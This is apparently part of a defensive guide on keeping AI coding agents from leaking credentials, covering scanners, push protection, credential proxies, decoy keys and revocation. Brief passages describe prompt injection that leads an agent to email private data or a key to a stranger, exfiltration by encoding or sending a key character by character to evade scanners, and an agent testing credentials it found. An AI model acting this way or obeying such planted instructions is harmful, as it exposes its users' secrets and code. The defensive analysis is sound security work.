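A miss is a real secret that the scanner overlooks, and a false alarm is a harmless string that it reports. Reducing one usually increases the other. If Ana lowered the randomness threshold far enough to catch "bluebell", the scanner would also report thousands of ordinary words. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) describes the opposite choice in the scanner ggshield, which skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms and so would have missed any secret in them.

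*AssetHarvester* (2024) describes a way to catch passwords like Ana's. Its tool follows values through the program and reports any that reach a function that logs in to a database, however ordinary they look. This works only for the database functions the tool recognizes.

### Measured detection rates

Scanners' detection rates depend heavily on the test material. The highest recent figures come from *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), which tested tools on 194 credentials found in the published JavaScript of 113 business web applications. The study's own scanner found 151 (78%) and Claude Opus found 166 (86%). A language model had helped compile the list of credentials, which may have favoured tools that search the way a model does.

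*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) compared three scanners and found that their ranking on invented test cases reversed on real code. In 292,527 lines from four open-source projects, one scanner raised ten alarms, all false. Six were for the same example address in documentation, which the scanner rated critical. The scanner could still be useful, since well-kept public projects may contain few real secrets, but a developer who sees only false alarms will probably start ignoring them.

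Neither study tested the files that coding assistants create. The closest figure is from Apiiro's survey of Claude Code settings files, where two popular scanners both missed 19% of the files with secrets.

### Where a scan can act

A secret is easy to remove before a commit because it hasn't yet entered Git's history. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) made a scanning tool for this stage generally available through its MCP server. A user can ask an agent to check the current changes, and the agent reports the file and line of each secret. But GitHub says users have to add the tool to their configuration themselves. The findings also appear only in the current chat, so a security team has no record of them.

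Push protection acts when a developer or agent uploads commits to GitHub. If GitHub recognises a supported secret, it rejects the upload until someone removes the secret or overrides the block. GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* lists several limits:

- It blocks only the types that are easiest to identify, and often only their newest versions.
- It skips uploads of more than 50 MB to public repositories.
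- If a login has two parts, such as an Amazon key and its ID, GitHub detects them only when both are in the same file.

GitHub also lets a secret through if the repository already has an alert for it. This spares developers repeated blocks, so a successful push doesn't prove the code is free of secrets.

Push protection can't check a software package that a developer publishes to npm straight from their computer. The developer has to scan the finished package, which may contain files that were never in the repository, like some of the Claude Code settings files that Lakera found.

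Scanning the context could keep a secret from reaching the model's provider, but the scan would have to cover more than source code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that an agent also takes in credentials that scripts print on the screen or that people write into plain-language instructions, and that existing detectors don't cover these. False alarms also do more damage when scanning the context, because an agent that receives a placeholder instead of a harmless value may write code that doesn't work.

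The last chance to catch a secret is to scan the agent's output. GitHub has checked code from its Copilot cloud agent since October 2025. In June 2026, it extended the check to agents such as Claude and Codex when they work on GitHub (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). The check is on by default, and the agent tries to fix any problem before finalising the pull request. GitHub says the check has prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities, but doesn't say how many were leaks or how many the check missed.

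GitHub goes further in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in build pipelines. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can't post anything directly. After it finishes, ordinary software limits the type and number of its proposed changes and removes secrets from them. This resembles the two-job split that protects pipeline tokens, but adds scanning.

### GitGuardian's figures

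GitGuardian, a security company that monitors public commits on GitHub, publishes the most widely quoted numbers on leaked secrets. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when they were found. The number that worked may be higher, because many types of secret can't be checked automatically.

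Many setup guides add to the problem by telling users to put a key directly into the configuration file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which required a credential. In that analysis, 53% used fixed keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a program limited access without giving it their password.

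GitGuardian also found that commits listing Claude Code as co-author leaked secrets about twice as often as public commits in general:

| Period in 2025 | Claude Code commits | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 3.2% | 1.5% of all public commits |
| August, the peak | 31 secrets per 1,000 commits | About 13 per 1,000 for commits by people alone |
| December | 13 secrets per 1,000 commits | About the same as for people alone |

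The monthly and yearly figures are inconsistent. A yearly rate of 3.2% means at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is more than in the worst month. GitGuardian may have counted the two differently, but it doesn't mention this in its description of the method. If the monthly counts are right, the fall towards December is more informative than the yearly average, because it suggests that the gap had closed by the end of the year.

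The comparison also doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. For much of the year, its commits were about twice as long as others, so each had more text that could contain a secret. People who use an agent may also have less experience or build more programs that need keys. GitGuardian identifies AI-assisted commits by an agent's account or a co-author line, so it counts AI-written code without either as human work.

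GitGuardian finds secrets by combining known patterns with machine learning. It counts secrets of error-prone types only if they worked when first found. The company reports that its filter against false alarms had a precision of about 99% in its own tests. It sells secret scanning, so it benefits from reporting large numbers of secrets. Outsiders can search the same public commits, but they can't easily repeat the filtering.

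GitGuardian also found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. People are apparently less careful in private repositories. This finding may matter more for assistants at work, because a company's agents read its internal repositories every day.

### What pattern matching can't see

Proprietary code has no distinctive format like that of a key. A pricing formula looks like any other formula, and the planned name of Ana's next version is just a word. A company could search outgoing text for exact copies of its own files, but the search would miss reworded versions.

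Even a key with a known format is hard to recognise once someone encodes it. Base64, a common way to write data using only letters, digits and a few symbols, turns the prefix "cmail_" into "Y21haWxf". A scanner can decode Base64 before searching, and GitHub does so for some types of key. But an attacker who controls an agent can choose any other encoding, or have the agent send the key in several pieces, as CamoLeak did one character at a time. Scanning is therefore much better at catching accidental leaks, where nobody has disguised the key, than at catching theft.

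### Keeping the real key outside

An agent can't reveal a key it never receives, however cleverly someone asks. It often needs only the result of using the key, such as a reply from an email service. A credential proxy makes this possible:

1. The developer stores the real key outside the agent's environment and gives the agent a meaningless placeholder.
2. The agent's program sends a request containing the placeholder.
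3. The proxy checks the destination, and if the developer has approved it, inserts the real key and forwards the request.

If planted instructions make the agent send the placeholder to a stranger, the stranger can't use it. Docker's sandboxes and Claude Code offer this method, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends it for keys to outside services.

Masking takes some care to set up in Claude Code. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials, so the user has to name each file and variable. The user should also name the hosts that may receive each key, because otherwise the proxy inserts it in requests to every allowed domain. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to insert the key, and this feature is still experimental. On a Mac, Claude Code can mask variables but can only block files, so programs that log in with a blocked key file stop working in the sandbox.

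The masking also applies only to commands run in the sandbox. Claude Code's separate file-reading tool can still open the original file unless a permission rule forbids it. A user who masks a key file but forgets to add that rule may believe the key is hidden when the model can read it.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows keep the keys for the model and for MCP servers in separate containers that the agent can't enter. GitHub describes a trade-off between security and usefulness, since coding agents need many of the programs and files on the machine. It therefore gives the agent read-only access to most of the file system and shows it empty folders in place of selected ones.

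A proxy stops an agent from revealing a key but not from misusing it. If Ana's agent is allowed to send email through the proxy, planted instructions could still make it send her planning note to a stranger from her own account. Whatever stores the real keys also becomes a more attractive target. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for keeping keys in a vault outside the model's context. It also mentions that the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to stored secrets in 2024 and told users to replace them.

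### Short-lived and narrow tokens

Besides limiting a token to one repository, a team can limit how long it works. If Ana's agent needs an hour for a task, its token can expire after that hour. Many of the settings files that Apiiro found had been public for months, so such a token would have expired long before most people found it. But a program that steals and uses tokens automatically needs only seconds, so narrow permissions matter too.

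The person or system that issues a new token for each task needs a more powerful credential, which should stay outside the agent's environment. *Secure your Codex workflows without exposing secrets* (1P_Blake, 2026) announces a connection between Codex and the password manager 1Password that issues credentials when a task needs them and keeps them out of the model's context. This description comes from the vendor, not from an independent test.

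### Decoy keys

A decoy key, or honeytoken, looks real but gives no access to anything. Its owner gets an alert when anyone tries to use it. Ana could put one in a settings file next to her real credentials, where a thief who collects everything would take it too.

Decoy keys can reveal thefts that scanners miss. Encoding a key can hide it from a scanner during the transfer, but the thief has to decode it before trying it, and trying a decoy sets off an alarm. No legitimate program should use a decoy, so any alarm deserves attention, although a curious colleague or an agent testing credentials it has found could also set one off.

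The alarm comes only after the theft and doesn't show Ana what else the thief took. Her source code may still have been stolen even if no alarm comes, because a thief who wants the code has no reason to try the key. GitGuardian sells honeytokens along with its scanner.

### What to revoke after an exposure

Revoking a credential means making the issuing service stop accepting it. Many owners only delete the credential from a file, which leaves it working. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. One reason is that several programs may use the same key, and they all stop working if the owner revokes it before installing a new one.

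On the 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, a malware campaign that spread through npm packages, each working secret appeared in about eight places on average. A team that searches only the repository will therefore miss most copies, but it doesn't have to find them all if it revokes the secret.

After an exposure, a team should revoke:

- every credential in the files, messages or tool results that left
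- every credential anywhere in the version history, if the history left too, as it did with Grok Build
- the agent's own login and any tokens in its environment, if an attacker could run commands there
- every credential the agent could read, if the logs don't show what it sent.

Secrets that remain only in a repository's history are easy to overlook. Rewriting the history removes them from the team's copy but not from copies other people have already made.

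A team replacing leaked keys should start with those that can publish software or change other accounts, because a thief can use them to reach more victims. The team should then check that each old key no longer works, since it can revoke the wrong one by mistake, as Cline did. It should also search the services' records for anything done with the key before it stopped working, such as creating another key.

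A developer can revoke a leaked password but not leaked source code. If the code for Ana's private reminder service leaks, she can change the mail password in it within minutes, but whoever has the code can keep reading it.
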